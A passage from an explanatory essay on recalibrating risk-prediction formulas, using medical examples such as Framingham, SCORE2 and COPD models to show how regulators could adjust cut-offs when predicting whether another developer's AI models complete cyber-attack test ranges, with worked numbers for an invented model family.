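If a formula built on one developer's models underestimates the chance of success for every model from another developer, the simplest repair is to raise all the predictions by the same amount in log-odds. Medical researchers call this recalibration-in-the-large. It keeps the formula's slope and replaces only its intercept, so testers need to estimate only one number from the second developer's models.

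### Fitting the new intercept

The old formula for the invented family B expected 20.2 completed runs, and testers observed 36. To correct it, they start from the equation that gave the calibration intercept in the validation:

log-odds of completing the range = *γ* + *L*

Researchers hold *L*, the old formula's log-odds, fixed as an "offset" and add only a constant, *γ*. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a study of stroke patients, recommends this when researchers suspect that the outcome is simply more or less common in the new setting.

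The fit makes the totals agree. It chooses the *γ* that makes the observed results most probable, which means maximising

sum over runs of [*y* × (*γ* + *L*) − ln(1 + e<sup>*γ* + *L*</sup>)]

where *y* is 1 for a completed run and 0 for a failed one. The derivative with respect to *γ* is the number of completed runs minus the sum of the predicted probabilities. At the maximum the derivative is zero, so the two are equal. For family B this happens at *γ* = 0.92:

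| Score | Old expected completions | New expected completions | Observed completions | Shift that would fit this model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 6 | 0.85 |
| 60 | 5.8 | 10.7 | 11 | 0.96 |
| 70 | 10.0 | 15.7 | 16 | 0.98 |
| All four | 20.2 | 36.0 | 36 | 0.92 |

The corrected formula is log-odds = −5.08 + 0.08 × score. It gives a 10% chance at a score of 36, whereas the old formula gave 10% at 47.5. Anyone who kept the old cut-off would wrongly pass family B's models with scores between 36 and 47.5. For example, a fifth model that scored 44 would have a predicted risk of 8% under the old formula and 17% under the new one. If family B had done worse than predicted, *γ* would be negative and the cut-off would rise.

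The correction can't change how the models rank by predicted risk, because it adds 0.92 to every model's log-odds and a higher log-odds always means a higher probability. The c-statistic for family B therefore stays at 0.74. If a predictor ranks a new family's models badly, a new intercept won't improve the ranking.

Multiplying every probability by the O/E ratio of 1.78 cannot replace the fit, because it would turn a predicted risk of 60% into 107%. Another shortcut uses only how often the outcome occurs in each setting. *Prediction of significant prostate cancer in biopsy-naïve men* adjusted a formula from a group in which 45.6% of men had significant cancer to match one in which 24.5% did, by adding the difference in log-odds, −0.95. The paper warns that this requires assumptions about the men's characteristics that might be critical. The shortcut requires similar assumptions about AI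 models. If family B completes the range more often than family A only because its models score higher, the formula already accounts for the difference, and the shortcut would count it twice.

### How far to trust the new cut-off

Family B's new cut-off of 36 is very uncertain. If all 100 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for *γ* would be about 0.47 to 1.36, which puts the cut-off between 31 and 42. If runs of the same model have a correlation of 0.2, as assumed earlier, the interval widens to about −0.15 to 1.98, and the cut-off could be anywhere from 23 to 49. The estimate of 36 is also lower than the score of every model that testers ran. Most of the evidence for it comes from the models that scored 60 and 70, which account for 27 of the 36 completions.

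The method fails if no run succeeds. No finite *γ* makes the expected total zero, so the fit keeps lowering the predicted risk toward zero for every model in the family. This could easily happen with real data, since AISI reported no completed attack for GLM-5.2 in ten runs of The Last Ones. Testers would then need to use a less demanding outcome, such as the number of steps completed, or work from the highest success rate consistent with the failures.

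Fitting the intercept makes the predicted and observed totals match, however badly the formula suits the family, so the match is no evidence that the corrected formula will work on the next model. That evidence has to come from models that weren't used to set the intercept.

### Heart disease in new populations

The best-known medical examples come from the Framingham Heart Study, which produced formulas for predicting heart disease from a white, middle-class American population. *Validation of the Framingham coronary heart disease prediction scores* (2001) tested them on 23,424 people in six other groups. They worked reasonably well for white and black Americans but predicted too much heart disease among Japanese American and Hispanic men and Native American women. When the researchers replaced Framingham's average risk factors and disease rate with those of each of these groups, the formulas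 worked well for them too.

Average risk can differ greatly between populations. Chan, Wun and colleagues (2004), in *An appraisal of the calibrated Framingham equation for Chinese*, report that the ten-year rate of coronary heart disease in a large Chinese study was a fifth of the rate in the Framingham study. A formula based on Framingham data could rank Chinese patients perfectly by risk and still lead doctors to treat many who didn't need it.

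Correcting the average level of predicted risk can also make competing formulas agree more closely. Pennells, Kaptoge and colleagues compared four formulas for predicting cardiovascular disease in *Equalization of four cardiovascular risk algorithms after systematic recalibration*, using data on 360,737 people from 86 studies. The four ranked people about equally well, but three predicted too much disease, by 10%, 41% and 52%, and the fourth predicted 10% too little. The original formulas classed between 29% and 39% of people aged 40 or over as high-risk, compared with between 22% and 24% after recalibration. Doctors using the original formulas would have had to start 44 to 51 high-risk people on statins to prevent one heart attack or stroke, compared with 37 to 39 after recalibration. Most of the disagreement between the formulas had been about the level of risk, which is encouraging for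 anyone who hopes to correct an AI predictor without rebuilding it.

SCORE2, a European formula, is recalibrated by region. In *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms*, the SCORE2 working group (2021) used data on 677,684 people in 13 countries to estimate how much each risk factor matters. It then set the level of risk separately for four regions of Europe, using death rates and records on 10.8 million people. A 50-year-old man who smokes has a ten-year risk of 5.9% in the lowest-risk region and 14.0% in the highest, given the same blood pressure and cholesterol. For a woman with the same risk factors, the figures are 4.2% and 13.7%.

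Moving from the lowest-risk region to the highest adds 0.95 to the man's log-odds and 1.29 to the woman's, so a single new intercept couldn't correct both. SCORE2 uses separate rates for each age group and sex, which is possible only because governments count deaths. Nobody keeps comparable records of how often each developer's models complete attacks. SCORE2 also assumes that risk factors have the same relative effect everywhere, and the working group had little data from the highest-risk countries to check this.

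A regional average can still be wrong for people in the region. *Beyond SCORE2*, a review focused on Romania, argues that a patient's predicted risk then depends on country of residence instead of physiology, and that countries vary internally. A regulator that applied the same correction to every model from one developer would face a similar objection.

### When a new intercept is enough

In a recent study of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease, the average level of predicted risk was almost the only thing wrong. In *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a formula for predicting death within five years of diagnosis, using 55,593 English patients diagnosed between 2004 and 2012. They tested it on 10,907 patients diagnosed later. It predicted that 24% would die, and 21% did.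 In London the gap was wider, 25% against 19%. The calibration slopes were 0.99 and 0.93, close to the ideal of 1, and replacing the intercept removed nearly all the average error.

The study also shows why it helps to estimate only one number when data are scarce. North East England had only 235 new patients. The old formula already predicted their survival almost exactly, and giving it a new intercept did no harm. A completely new formula fitted to those patients had a calibration slope of 0.29 after correction for overfitting, so its predictions were far too extreme. Testers with four models from a new developer have far less data, so they have even more reason to start with the intercept.

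Elayan and colleagues then tried a correction that needed no new patients. They set the level of predicted risk using only the most recent part of the old data, from 2010 to 2012, and tested the result on the later patients. The error in predicted survival fell from 3.0 percentage points to less than 1, though they warn that this could be partly chance. AI testers could similarly set a predictor's level of risk using only the source developers' latest models before applying it to other developers' models.

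Lim, Mehareen and colleagues (2026), in *ACCEPT 3.0*, corrected a larger error. They tested a formula that predicts flare-ups of COPD on 5,181 patients in 18 countries, and the number of patients who had flare-ups was only 57% of the number predicted. When they gave each country its own intercept and applied one slope correction to all of them, the ratio rose to 99%. But they calculated that figure on the same patients they had used to make the correction, so a ratio close to 100% was to be expected. They also worked out how to choose an intercept for a country outside the study from its background rate of flare-ups.

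A correction fitted to one group of people can fail on another, even when both come from the same city and ethnic group. Health officials in Singapore use a version of the Framingham formula whose average predicted risk was corrected using data from one local group. Lim, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations*, tested it on a second local group, whose average age was 58 instead of 45. Chinese men in the second group had about half as much heart disease as the formula predicted. A correction fitted to a developer's small models might likewise fail on its flagship.

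### When the average hides the error

Four formulas for hip replacement patients show that the size of the average error is a poor guide to whether a new intercept will be enough. Belt, Smulders and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical prediction models for patients undergoing total hip arthroplasty*, tested them on Dutch patients:

| Outcome | Average error (*γ*) | Slope before new intercept | Slope after |
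|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat surgery for dislocation within 6 months | −0.39 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Repeat surgery for fracture within 6 months | −0.30 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Death within 6 months | 0.12 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Any repeat surgery within 5 years | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first two formulas had the larger average errors, and a new intercept made most of the needed correction. The last two were nearly right on average but badly wrong about how steeply risk rises, so checking only the totals would have made them look the most trustworthy. The last formula also had a c-statistic of 0.53, barely better than chance, which no recalibration could improve.

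Correcting the average can make some predictions worse. In *External validation and update of the J-ACCESS model in an Italian cohort*, Petretta, Megna and colleagues (2023) applied a Japanese formula for predicting serious heart problems to 3,623 patients in Naples. These problems were about twice as common there as in the Japanese study (8.2% against 4.3%), so the new intercept raised every patient's predicted risk by 0.59 in log-odds. The average error fell from 3.4 percentage points to 2.4, but the largest grew from 22.6 to 35.4. The slope was only 0.56, which means the formula had already overstated the risk of the patients it ranked highest, and the correction raised their predictions further.

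The Framingham formula had a similar problem in older Americans. *Framingham Risk Score and Alternatives for Prediction of Coronary Heart Disease* found that it understated women's risk by 51%. After recalibration, the formula overstated the risk of women in the upper half by a factor of 1.4.

### Differences between AI models that a new intercept can correct

A new intercept is the right correction when every model in the target family needs the same shift in log-odds. The clearest AI example is a uniform gap in elicitation. Suppose outside testers use agent software that suits family B poorly on the short tasks, and each of its models scores *d* points too low. The real score is then *x* + *d*, and the formula should be

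log-odds = −6 + 0.08 × (*x* + *d*) = (−6 + 0.08*d*) + 0.08*x*

Only the intercept has changed. A gap of 11.5 points would explain family B's entire shift of 0.92. Training all of a developer's models equally on test-like tasks would cause the opposite shift, as long as the training added about the same number of points to each score and didn't help on the range.

Testers can check whether a shift is uniform only if they have several models with different scores. Family B's four shifts are similar, ranging from 0.81 to 0.98, but this is weak evidence of a uniform shift because each has a standard error of between 0.4 and 0.6 even if the runs are independent. With only one model, some shift will always fit exactly. For example, a shift of −0.91 would exactly correct the prediction of GPT-5.5's exploit-writing score from Anthropic's two models, but testers can't tell from this whether OpenAI's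 other models need the same shift.

Even a uniform shift may have a temporary cause. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) criticise researchers who adjust a formula without asking why it was wrong, and they include the Framingham work among their examples. They imagine a formula that predicts whether cancer will return, but fails at a second hospital because the laboratory there grades tumours differently. If that hospital is about to adopt the usual grading method, the original formula will soon work better there than an adjusted one.

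An AI tester could make the same mistake. If a set-up error like AISI's on Zero Energy gave family B extra starting access and the testers didn't notice, the fitted shift would include the benefit of that access and overstate the risk of every later model they tested properly. Looking for the cause takes time, though, and Swaminathan and colleagues accept that even a partial explanation is useful. A regulator could reasonably lower a cut-off during the investigation, but should want an explanation before raising one.

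### Shifts that vary from model to model

Many differences between AI models don't produce a uniform shift. Suppose every model in a family refuses, and so fails, 30% of its runs on the range. A model that would otherwise succeed 10% of the time succeeds 7% of the time, a shift of −0.39 in log-odds. One that would otherwise succeed 90% of the time succeeds 63% of the time, a shift of −1.67. Larger token budgets probably have uneven effects too, since AISI found that recent models gain the most from them.

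Shifts that grow with capability are most dangerous when testers can run only a family's weaker models. For example, a family might need a shift of 0.2 at a score of 40, and 0.4 more for every further ten points. Testers run the models that score 40 and 50 and fit a single shift of 0.47, which makes the predicted total for those two models match the observed total exactly. But for the model that scores 70, the corrected formula gives a 52% chance of completing the attack, when the true chance is 73%.

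Leaked test answers usually don't raise every score equally either. If a family's models have memorised the answers to 20% of the short tasks, a model that would have scored 40 gets 52, while one that would have scored 70 gets only 76, because it could already solve most of the leaked tasks. A new intercept would still correct much of the error. The correction is more dangerous when the developer removes the leaked answers from its next model's training data, because it would then lower the predicted risk of a model whose score isn't inflated.

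## Larger corrections with a few results from the new family

A new intercept was enough for the invented family B because its models' success rose with their scores about as steeply as the old formula predicted. Suppose the same 36 completions had fallen differently among the four models, each of which still had 25 runs:

| Score | Old formula expects | With a new intercept | With a new intercept and slope | Observed |
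|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 6.9 | 7 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 8 |
| 60 | 5.8 | 10.7 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 70 | 10.0 | 15.7 | 11.1 | 11 |

The intercept correction depends only on the total, so it is 0.92 again and puts the cut-off at 36 again. But it now predicts less than half of the weakest model's completions and far too many for the strongest. A better correction changes the slope as well:

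log-odds of completing the range = *δ* + *S* × *L*

Here *L* is still the old formula's log-odds. The fit gives *δ* = −0.09 and *S* = 0.31, which turns the formula into −1.94 + 0.0246 × score. At a score of zero, the predicted chance of completing the range is 12.6%. The regulator wants safeguards at 10%, which corresponds to a score of about −11. No model can have that score, so this test can't clear any model of family B.

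The estimate at zero is far from the data, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 54% even if all the runs are independent. The regulator needs evidence that a model is below 10% and doesn't have it at any score. The c-statistic has also dropped from 0.74 to 0.58, so the test is only slightly better than chance at ranking family B's models by risk. This could happen if the developer had trained some of its models much more heavily than others on short hacking tasks, which would spread out their scores but not their abilities.

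### The ladder of updates

Medical statisticians arrange corrections like these in a ladder, from changing one number to starting again. Moons, Kengne and colleagues (2012), in *Risk prediction models*, give a version based on work by Steyerberg, Janssen and others. In shortened form, for a predictor that uses scores *x*₁ to *x*ₚ on *p* different tests, it looks like this:

| Update | Log-odds of the outcome | Numbers to estimate | Reason for it |
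|---|---|---|---|
| New intercept | *γ* + *L* | 1 | The outcome is more or less common at every score |
| New intercept and slope | *δ* + *S* × *L* | 2 | All the scores matter more, or less, than before |
| One coefficient adjusted as well | *δ* + *S* × *L* + *c* × *x*₁ | 3 | One test predicts differently |
| All coefficients re-estimated | *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₚ*x*ₚ | *p* + 1 | Every test may predict differently |
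| New predictor *z* added | *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₚ*x*ₚ + *d* × *z* | *p* + 2 | The old tests miss something important |
| New formula | Any | Depends on the formula | Nothing in the old one is worth keeping |

Estimating a new intercept requires at least one success and one failure. Estimating a new slope also requires models with clearly different scores. Re-estimating every coefficient requires more than *p* + 1 models, where *p* is the number of tests, and scores on those tests must not all rise and fall together. Family B's predictor uses only one test, so re-estimating every coefficient is the same as fitting a new intercept and slope.

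Larger corrections take a lot of data. In *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004) updated a formula for predicting death after a heart attack, using samples that ranged from 200 patients, 14 of whom died, to 10,000 patients, 700 of whom died. They preferred the simple updates, and would re-estimate coefficients only with a fairly large sample and with shrinkage, which pulls the new coefficients back towards their recalibrated values. Shrinkage doesn't solve the problem of too little data, though. Earlier studies had found that it improves predictions on average, but Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues simulated how much the benefit varies and found that improvement isn't guaranteed (*Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*).

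If testers grade runs by whether they stall early, get halfway or finish, they have more numbers to estimate than if they record only success or failure. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, work out how many more for outcomes without a natural order. With three outcomes, correcting the intercepts alone takes two numbers, and re-estimating everything takes twice as many as with two outcomes. They recommend a full revision only when there are many cases of each outcome. Treating the grades as ordered steps requires fewer estimates, because one slope can then serve for all of them.

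In the second version of family B the old test is nearly useless, so the most promising update is to add a new predictor, perhaps a cheap test of whether a model can keep a long plan going. Nieboer, Vergouwe and Ankerst (2016), in *Improving prediction models with new markers*, found that adding a predictor led to overfitting when they re-estimated many coefficients at once. It worked better to combine the new data with the original data and estimate the missing values of the new predictor. Patients from an old study usually can't be tested again, but AI testers can often do better than estimating, because the source family's models may still be available for them to run the new test on.

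### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, offer a rule for deciding how far up the ladder to go. It compares the fully re-estimated formula with simpler ones, using

test statistic = 2 × (log-likelihood of the re-estimated formula − log-likelihood of the simpler one)

The log-likelihood measures how probable a formula makes the observed results. Testers choose a significance level, usually 5%, and go through the simpler formulas in order:

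1. Compare the re-estimated formula with the original, using a chi-squared distribution with *p* + 1 degrees of freedom. If the difference isn't significant, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare it with the original plus a new intercept, using *p* degrees of freedom. If the difference isn't significant, change only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the original plus a new intercept and slope, using *p* − 1 degrees of freedom. If the difference isn't significant, change those two numbers. If it is, use the re-estimated formula.

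In one example, researchers applied a formula for recognising harmless prostate cancers to 278 new men, among whom such cancers were much more common. The average error was very large, at 2.58 in log-odds, but the slope was 1.01. A fully re-estimated formula fitted significantly better than the original, which might have persuaded researchers to adopt it, but it was overfitted, with a corrected slope of 0.86, or 0.76 with only the first 100 men. The closed procedure selected a new intercept, which avoided the overfitting. For 822 patients with brain injuries, it selected full re-estimation, although the original formula had almost no average error. With smaller samples of those patients, it mostly selected a simpler correction.

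The procedure also gives sensible answers for family B if the runs are independent. For the first set of results, the statistic is 15.2 against the original formula (*p* = 0.0005) and 0.1 against the new intercept (*p* = 0.8), so the procedure changes only the intercept. For the second set, the statistics are 23.1 (*p* = 0.00001) and 8.0 (*p* = 0.005), so it changes the slope too. Step 3 does not apply because there is only one test.

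But runs of the same model aren't independent. If their correlation is 0.2, as before, dividing each statistic by 5.8 roughly corrects for this. The first comparison then gives a *p*-value of 0.27 for the first set of results and 0.14 for the second. The procedure keeps the old formula both times, even though family B completed the range 36 times when the formula predicted 20.

Doctors with plenty of patients can reasonably guard against overfitting by keeping the original formula until there is strong evidence against it. A regulator with four models shouldn't require evidence that strong when the formula seems to understate the danger. The procedure is better suited to corrections that would raise the cut-off, because a mistaken one could clear a dangerous model.

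### Borrowing strength from other families

Testers don't have to choose between the old formula and family B's own results. A hierarchical model combines them, by treating each family's intercept shift as a draw from a common distribution:

shift of a family ~ normal(*μ*, *τ*²)

Here *μ* is the average shift across families and *τ* is the standard deviation between them. If a family's own results give a shift *g* with standard error *s*, the combined estimate is

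*w* × *g* + (1 − *w*) × *μ*, where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²)

With few runs, *s* is large and the estimate stays near the average. As runs accumulate, it moves towards the family's own value. The table below uses the first version of family B and assumes that the old formula is right for the average family (*μ* = 0), that *τ* is 0.5, and that the shift estimated from family B's runs alone stays at 0.92 as runs are added.

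| Runs of each of the four models | Shift if runs are independent | Cut-off | Shift if correlation is 0.2 | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 47.5 | 0 | 47.5 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 46 | 0.15 | 46 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 42 | 0.32 | 43 |
| 25 | 0.76 | 38 | 0.42 | 42 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 37 | 0.45 | 42 |

With correlated runs, the estimate gets at most about halfway to family B's own value, because four models can't reliably show what the whole family is like.

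The cut-off depends heavily on *τ*. With 25 correlated runs per model, a *τ* of 0.2 would leave it at 46 and a *τ* of 1 would lower it to 39. Testers have to estimate *τ* from the few families they have already tested. If three families have shifts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for *τ* runs from 0.26 to 3.1. With the same standard deviation, the interval is 0.30 to 1.4 for five families and 0.34 to 0.91 for ten. These intervals understate the uncertainty because they assume that testers know each family's shift exactly.

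*Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) shows the same difficulty with coaching programmes for a school test. Data from eight schools gave a reasonable estimate of the spread in the programmes' effects, without any real assumption about the answer. With only three of the schools, the analysis gave weight to implausibly large spreads. With one or two groups it breaks down, in effect treating the spread as infinite and using nothing from one group to estimate the effect in another. For fewer than about five groups, Gelman suggests a weakly informative prior, a mild assumption that makes very large spreads unlikely. AI testers would nearly always need such a prior, and they should report how the cut-off changes when they vary it.

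Families may also differ in slope, as the second version of family B does. Debray and colleagues point out that groups of patients can differ both in their baseline risk and in how strongly each predictor matters. A hierarchical model can give every family its own slope, but testers must then also estimate the spread of slopes from the same handful of families.

Another way to borrow from old cases is to give more weight to those that resemble the new ones. Elayan and colleagues tried this with their lung patients. In the small North East group, weighting did better than a new formula, with a slope of 0.77 against 0.29, but worse than recalibrating the old formula.

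### When no run succeeds

A new family may not complete the range at all. No finite intercept fits such a result, but the failures still limit how high the success rate can be. If a model's true rate is *q*, the chance of 25 failures in a row is (1 − *q*)²⁵. This falls to 5% when

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 11.3%

A model that fails all 25 runs could still have a success rate of up to about 11%, using a one-sided 95% bound. If the regulator's limit is 10%, clearing the model would take 29 failures with no successes. Ten failures with no successes, the result AISI reported for GLM-5.2, only rule out rates above 26%.

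Adding a prior produces a finite estimate. If every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the estimate after 25 failures is 3.7%, with an upper bound of 10.9%. Firth's correction, a common penalised fit, amounts here to adding half a success and half a failure. It gives an estimate of 1.9%, and the matching prior gives an upper bound of 7.3%. The two methods put the model on opposite sides of the regulator's limit, even though both look neutral, so testers should choose the prior before they see the results.

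A prior based on other families is more informative. Suppose a model scored 60, for which the old formula predicts a 23% success rate, and then failed all 25 attempts. The penalised estimate of its success rate is 12% if *τ* is 0.5 and 6% if *τ* is 1, so the other families' results make the regulator more cautious. They would make the regulator less cautious about a model that scored 40, because the old formula predicts a success rate below 6% before anyone has tested it. A regulator could then clear that model mainly because of how other developers' models behaved.

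Getting more information out of the failed runs is usually better. The biology trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) recorded the furthest step each participant reached in a laboratory task, and modelled the odds of getting further with a language model's help. It also pooled success rates across its five tasks with a hierarchical model. AISI's step counts would allow a similar analysis of ranges. Such an analysis would assume that whatever helps a model through the early steps also helps with the later ones, and GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 gives some reason to doubt this.

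### Which runs to pay for first

If testers can do only a few runs, they should usually start with the family's strongest model. It is the most likely to be dangerous, and its runs also give the most information about the intercept. A run is most informative when success and failure are about equally likely, so under the old formula one run of the model that scored 70 gives more information than four runs of the model that scored 40.

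After testing the strongest model, testers should run the strongest one that the current cut-off would clear, since nobody else is likely to notice if the formula is wrong about it. In the second version of family B, the strongest model completed the range 11 times, close to the 10 that the old formula predicted. Testers who had run only that model would have concluded that the formula was fine. But the model that scored 40, below the old cut-off, completed the range in 28% of its runs instead of the predicted 6%.

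After that, testers can use the results so far to choose which model to run next. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) proposes sending each new run to the case whose outcome is least certain, which for a regulator is the model least clearly above or below the 10% limit. Testers can usually identify a dangerous model quickly, because three successes in the first five runs would happen less than 1% of the time if the true rate were 10%. A safe model still needs its 29 failures, which would cost about $2,500 at the $85 AISI paid for a run of Opus. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) develops stopping rules of this sort for AI tests. Testers should fix the rule in advance, or they may be tempted to stop as soon as the results look reassuring.

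The computing budget for each run also matters. A failure at 100 million tokens is good evidence that the model would fail at 10 million too, but a failure at 10 million is little evidence about an attacker who can afford 100 million. Testers with little money should generally choose fewer runs at the larger budget and record the model's progress throughout. Each long run then also shows what a shorter one would have achieved, as long as the model doesn't adjust its pace to the token limit.

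Attackers can also try again after a failure. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Polo and Mesquita, 2026) used five attempts at each of a set of mathematics and science questions to estimate success over as many as 60 attempts. Assuming that a system could never answer a question it had failed five times gave average errors of 13 to 15 percentage points. Estimating how success rates vary across all the questions cut the errors to between 1 and 7 points. This method could save money on short tasks, but it relies on pooling many questions. Even with 30 questions, the confidence intervals were 25 to 30 points wide, and testers have only a few ranges.

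### New versions of an updated family

A correction fitted to one generation of models may not suit the next. Moons and colleagues recommend validating an updated formula before using it, as if it were new. AI testers have good reason to do the same, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in every completed run.

A formula can be checked often without being changed often. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) compared ways of updating a formula for survival after lung transplants. Applied every three months, the closed procedure left the formula unchanged 12 times out of 24, changed only the intercept three times, changed the intercept and slope four times, and re-estimated everything five times. Updating every time would have meant 24 changes,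 some of them probably in response to noise.

For AI models, retesting after certain events is more useful than retesting on a fixed schedule. A new version needs fresh runs on the range if the developer has changed its training substantially, if its score falls outside those already tested, or if the reason for the old correction may no longer apply. These runs are most urgent when the corrected formula would clear the new version, because a version that scores above the cut-off will get safeguards anyway.

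Testers then have to decide how much the old results should still count. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022) reviewed 70 papers of advice in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, and describe a "forgetting factor" that gives less weight to data from earlier patients. They found little guidance on repeated updating, and no framework for validating a formula that keeps changing. Testers can partly address this by recording the formula's prediction for each new model version before testing that version, comparing the prediction with the result, and only then using the result to update the formula.

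## Choosing the new cut-off

A cut-off can be a level of risk, such as a 10% chance that a model completes the range, or the test score at which a formula predicts that risk. When testers corrected the formula for the first version of the invented family B, the risk cut-off stayed at 10% but the matching score fell from 47.5 to 36. A regulator who kept the cut-off at 47.5 would accept a 22% chance of a completed attack from family B but only a 10% chance from family A.

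Recalibration finds the score that matches a chosen level of risk, but the regulator still has to choose the level. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) argues that a statistician can't calculate the right level from the data alone, because it depends on how serious the consequences of mistakes are.

### From the cost of mistakes to a level of risk

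Let *p* be the probability that a model would cause serious harm without safeguards. If the regulator does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C(miss). If it requires safeguards, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm), since the safeguards are wasted only if the model would have done no harm. The two costs are equal when

*p* = C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

Above that level, requiring safeguards has the lower expected loss. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, *p* is 1/(1 + 9), the 10% in the example. Applying the rule to family B means treating the chance of completing the range as the chance of serious harm. This is a large simplification, because harm also depends on who uses the model and how well their targets defend themselves.

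Wynants and colleagues assign harms to the outcomes of using a formula that predicts ovarian cancer. They put the harm of a missed cancer at 95, because about 95% of those patients would die or become severely ill, and the harm of an unnecessary operation at 5. Treatment doesn't save everyone, so they put the harm of a detected cancer at 15. Detecting a cancer therefore prevents 80 units of harm, 16 times the harm of an unnecessary operation, and the cut-off is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. At that cut-off the formula caught 98% of cancers. Minimising the total number of errors treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary operation. It gave a cut-off of 31%, which caught only 88% of cancers.

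The same adjustment applies to AI safeguards that don't fully work. If they prevent only half the harm, requiring them when they are needed does 4.5 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, instead of 9 times, and the cut-off rises to 18%. It rises because there is less reason to require weaker safeguards. The regulator should then consider a stronger measure, such as delaying the release, which would have its own drawbacks and therefore its own cut-off.

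The ratio of 9 to 1 is only an illustration. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses 10 to 1 for alerts in a company's security centre, which gives a cut-off of 9.1%. Under British guidelines, doctors refer patients for cancer tests at a risk of 3%, which implies a ratio of about 32 to 1. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* objects to using 3% for every cancer, because the harm of the tests and the benefit of early treatment differ from one cancer to another. A regulator has at least as much reason to use different cut-offs for hacking and biological weapons.

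### Net benefit

Once the costs are settled, the regulator can compare cut-offs by their results. Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure for this, called net benefit, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006):

net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ)

Here *n* is the number of cases and *p*ₜ is the risk cut-off. At a cut-off of 10%, the last factor is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel one correct alarm. Never requiring safeguards has a net benefit of zero.

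Suppose family B also has two smaller models, which score 20 and 30 and complete the range in 1 and 2 of their 25 runs. Counting each run as a case, as in the validation, gives 150 cases and 39 completions:

| Rule | Models that get safeguards | Their completed runs | Their failed runs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cut-off, 47.5 | 3 | 33 | 42 | 0.189 |
| Corrected cut-off, 36 | 4 | 36 | 64 | 0.193 |
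| Every model | 6 | 39 | 111 | 0.178 |

The corrected cut-off does best, but not by much. It changes the decision only for the model that scored 40, which completed 12% of its runs, barely above the limit. Correcting the cut-off would matter more for a model that scored 47, whose risk is about 21%.

The regulator's view of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can matter more than the correction. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the risk cut-off is 1% and the corrected score cut-off drops by 30 points, from 36 to 6, whereas recalibration moved it by only 11.5. All six models would then get safeguards with or without the correction. Similarly, Riley and colleagues found that their breast cancer formula had no advantage over treating everyone when the cut-off was below 38%.

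### How large a safety margin?

The corrected cut-off of 36 is a best estimate, and family B may be more dangerous than this estimate implies. A cautious regulator could use the one-sided 95% upper bound on the intercept shift instead of the estimated shift. This lowers the cut-off to about 31 if all 100 original runs are independent, and to about 25 if they provide only as much information as 17 independent runs.

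A respectable argument against any such margin is that we should choose whichever option is likely to turn out best, whether we are 51% or 99% sure of it. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) describe this view in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2025) agree in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* that uncertainty should affect whether to collect more data, not which option to adopt in the meantime. On this view, the regulator should average the risk over all plausible shifts. With 17 independent runs, that lowers the cut-off only from 36 to about 35.

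Lowering the cut-off to 25 is therefore much more cautious than the 9 to 1 ratio requires. The corrected formula predicts a risk of 4.4% at that score, so the regulator is acting as if a miss were about 22 times as bad as a false alarm. Engineers similarly tighten tolerances to allow for measurement error. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) describes these "guard bands" as rough substitutes for a rule based on costs.

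A margin is still reasonable when one mistake is much harder to undo than the other. The regulator can lift unnecessary safeguards after more testing, but nobody can recall published weights, and the 9 to 1 ratio may not account for that difference. The regulator should state the ratio and the margin separately. Otherwise, someone who has already rated a miss as worse to allow for uncertainty would count the same uncertainty again in the margin.

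### What more testing is worth

Because of the margin, models that score between 25 and 36 get safeguards they probably don't need. More runs of the same four models would barely help, because even an unlimited number would raise the cut-off only to about 26. Testing four more models 25 times each would raise the cut-off to about 28, if the estimated shift stayed the same.

It may be better to test the model itself. For example, a new model that scores 30 has a predicted risk of 6.4%, but given the uncertainty about family B, there is about a 19% chance that its true risk is above 10%. If unnecessary safeguards would cost $1 million and missing a dangerous model would cost $9 million, knowing the true risk would save about $60,000 on average. The saving grows in proportion to these costs.

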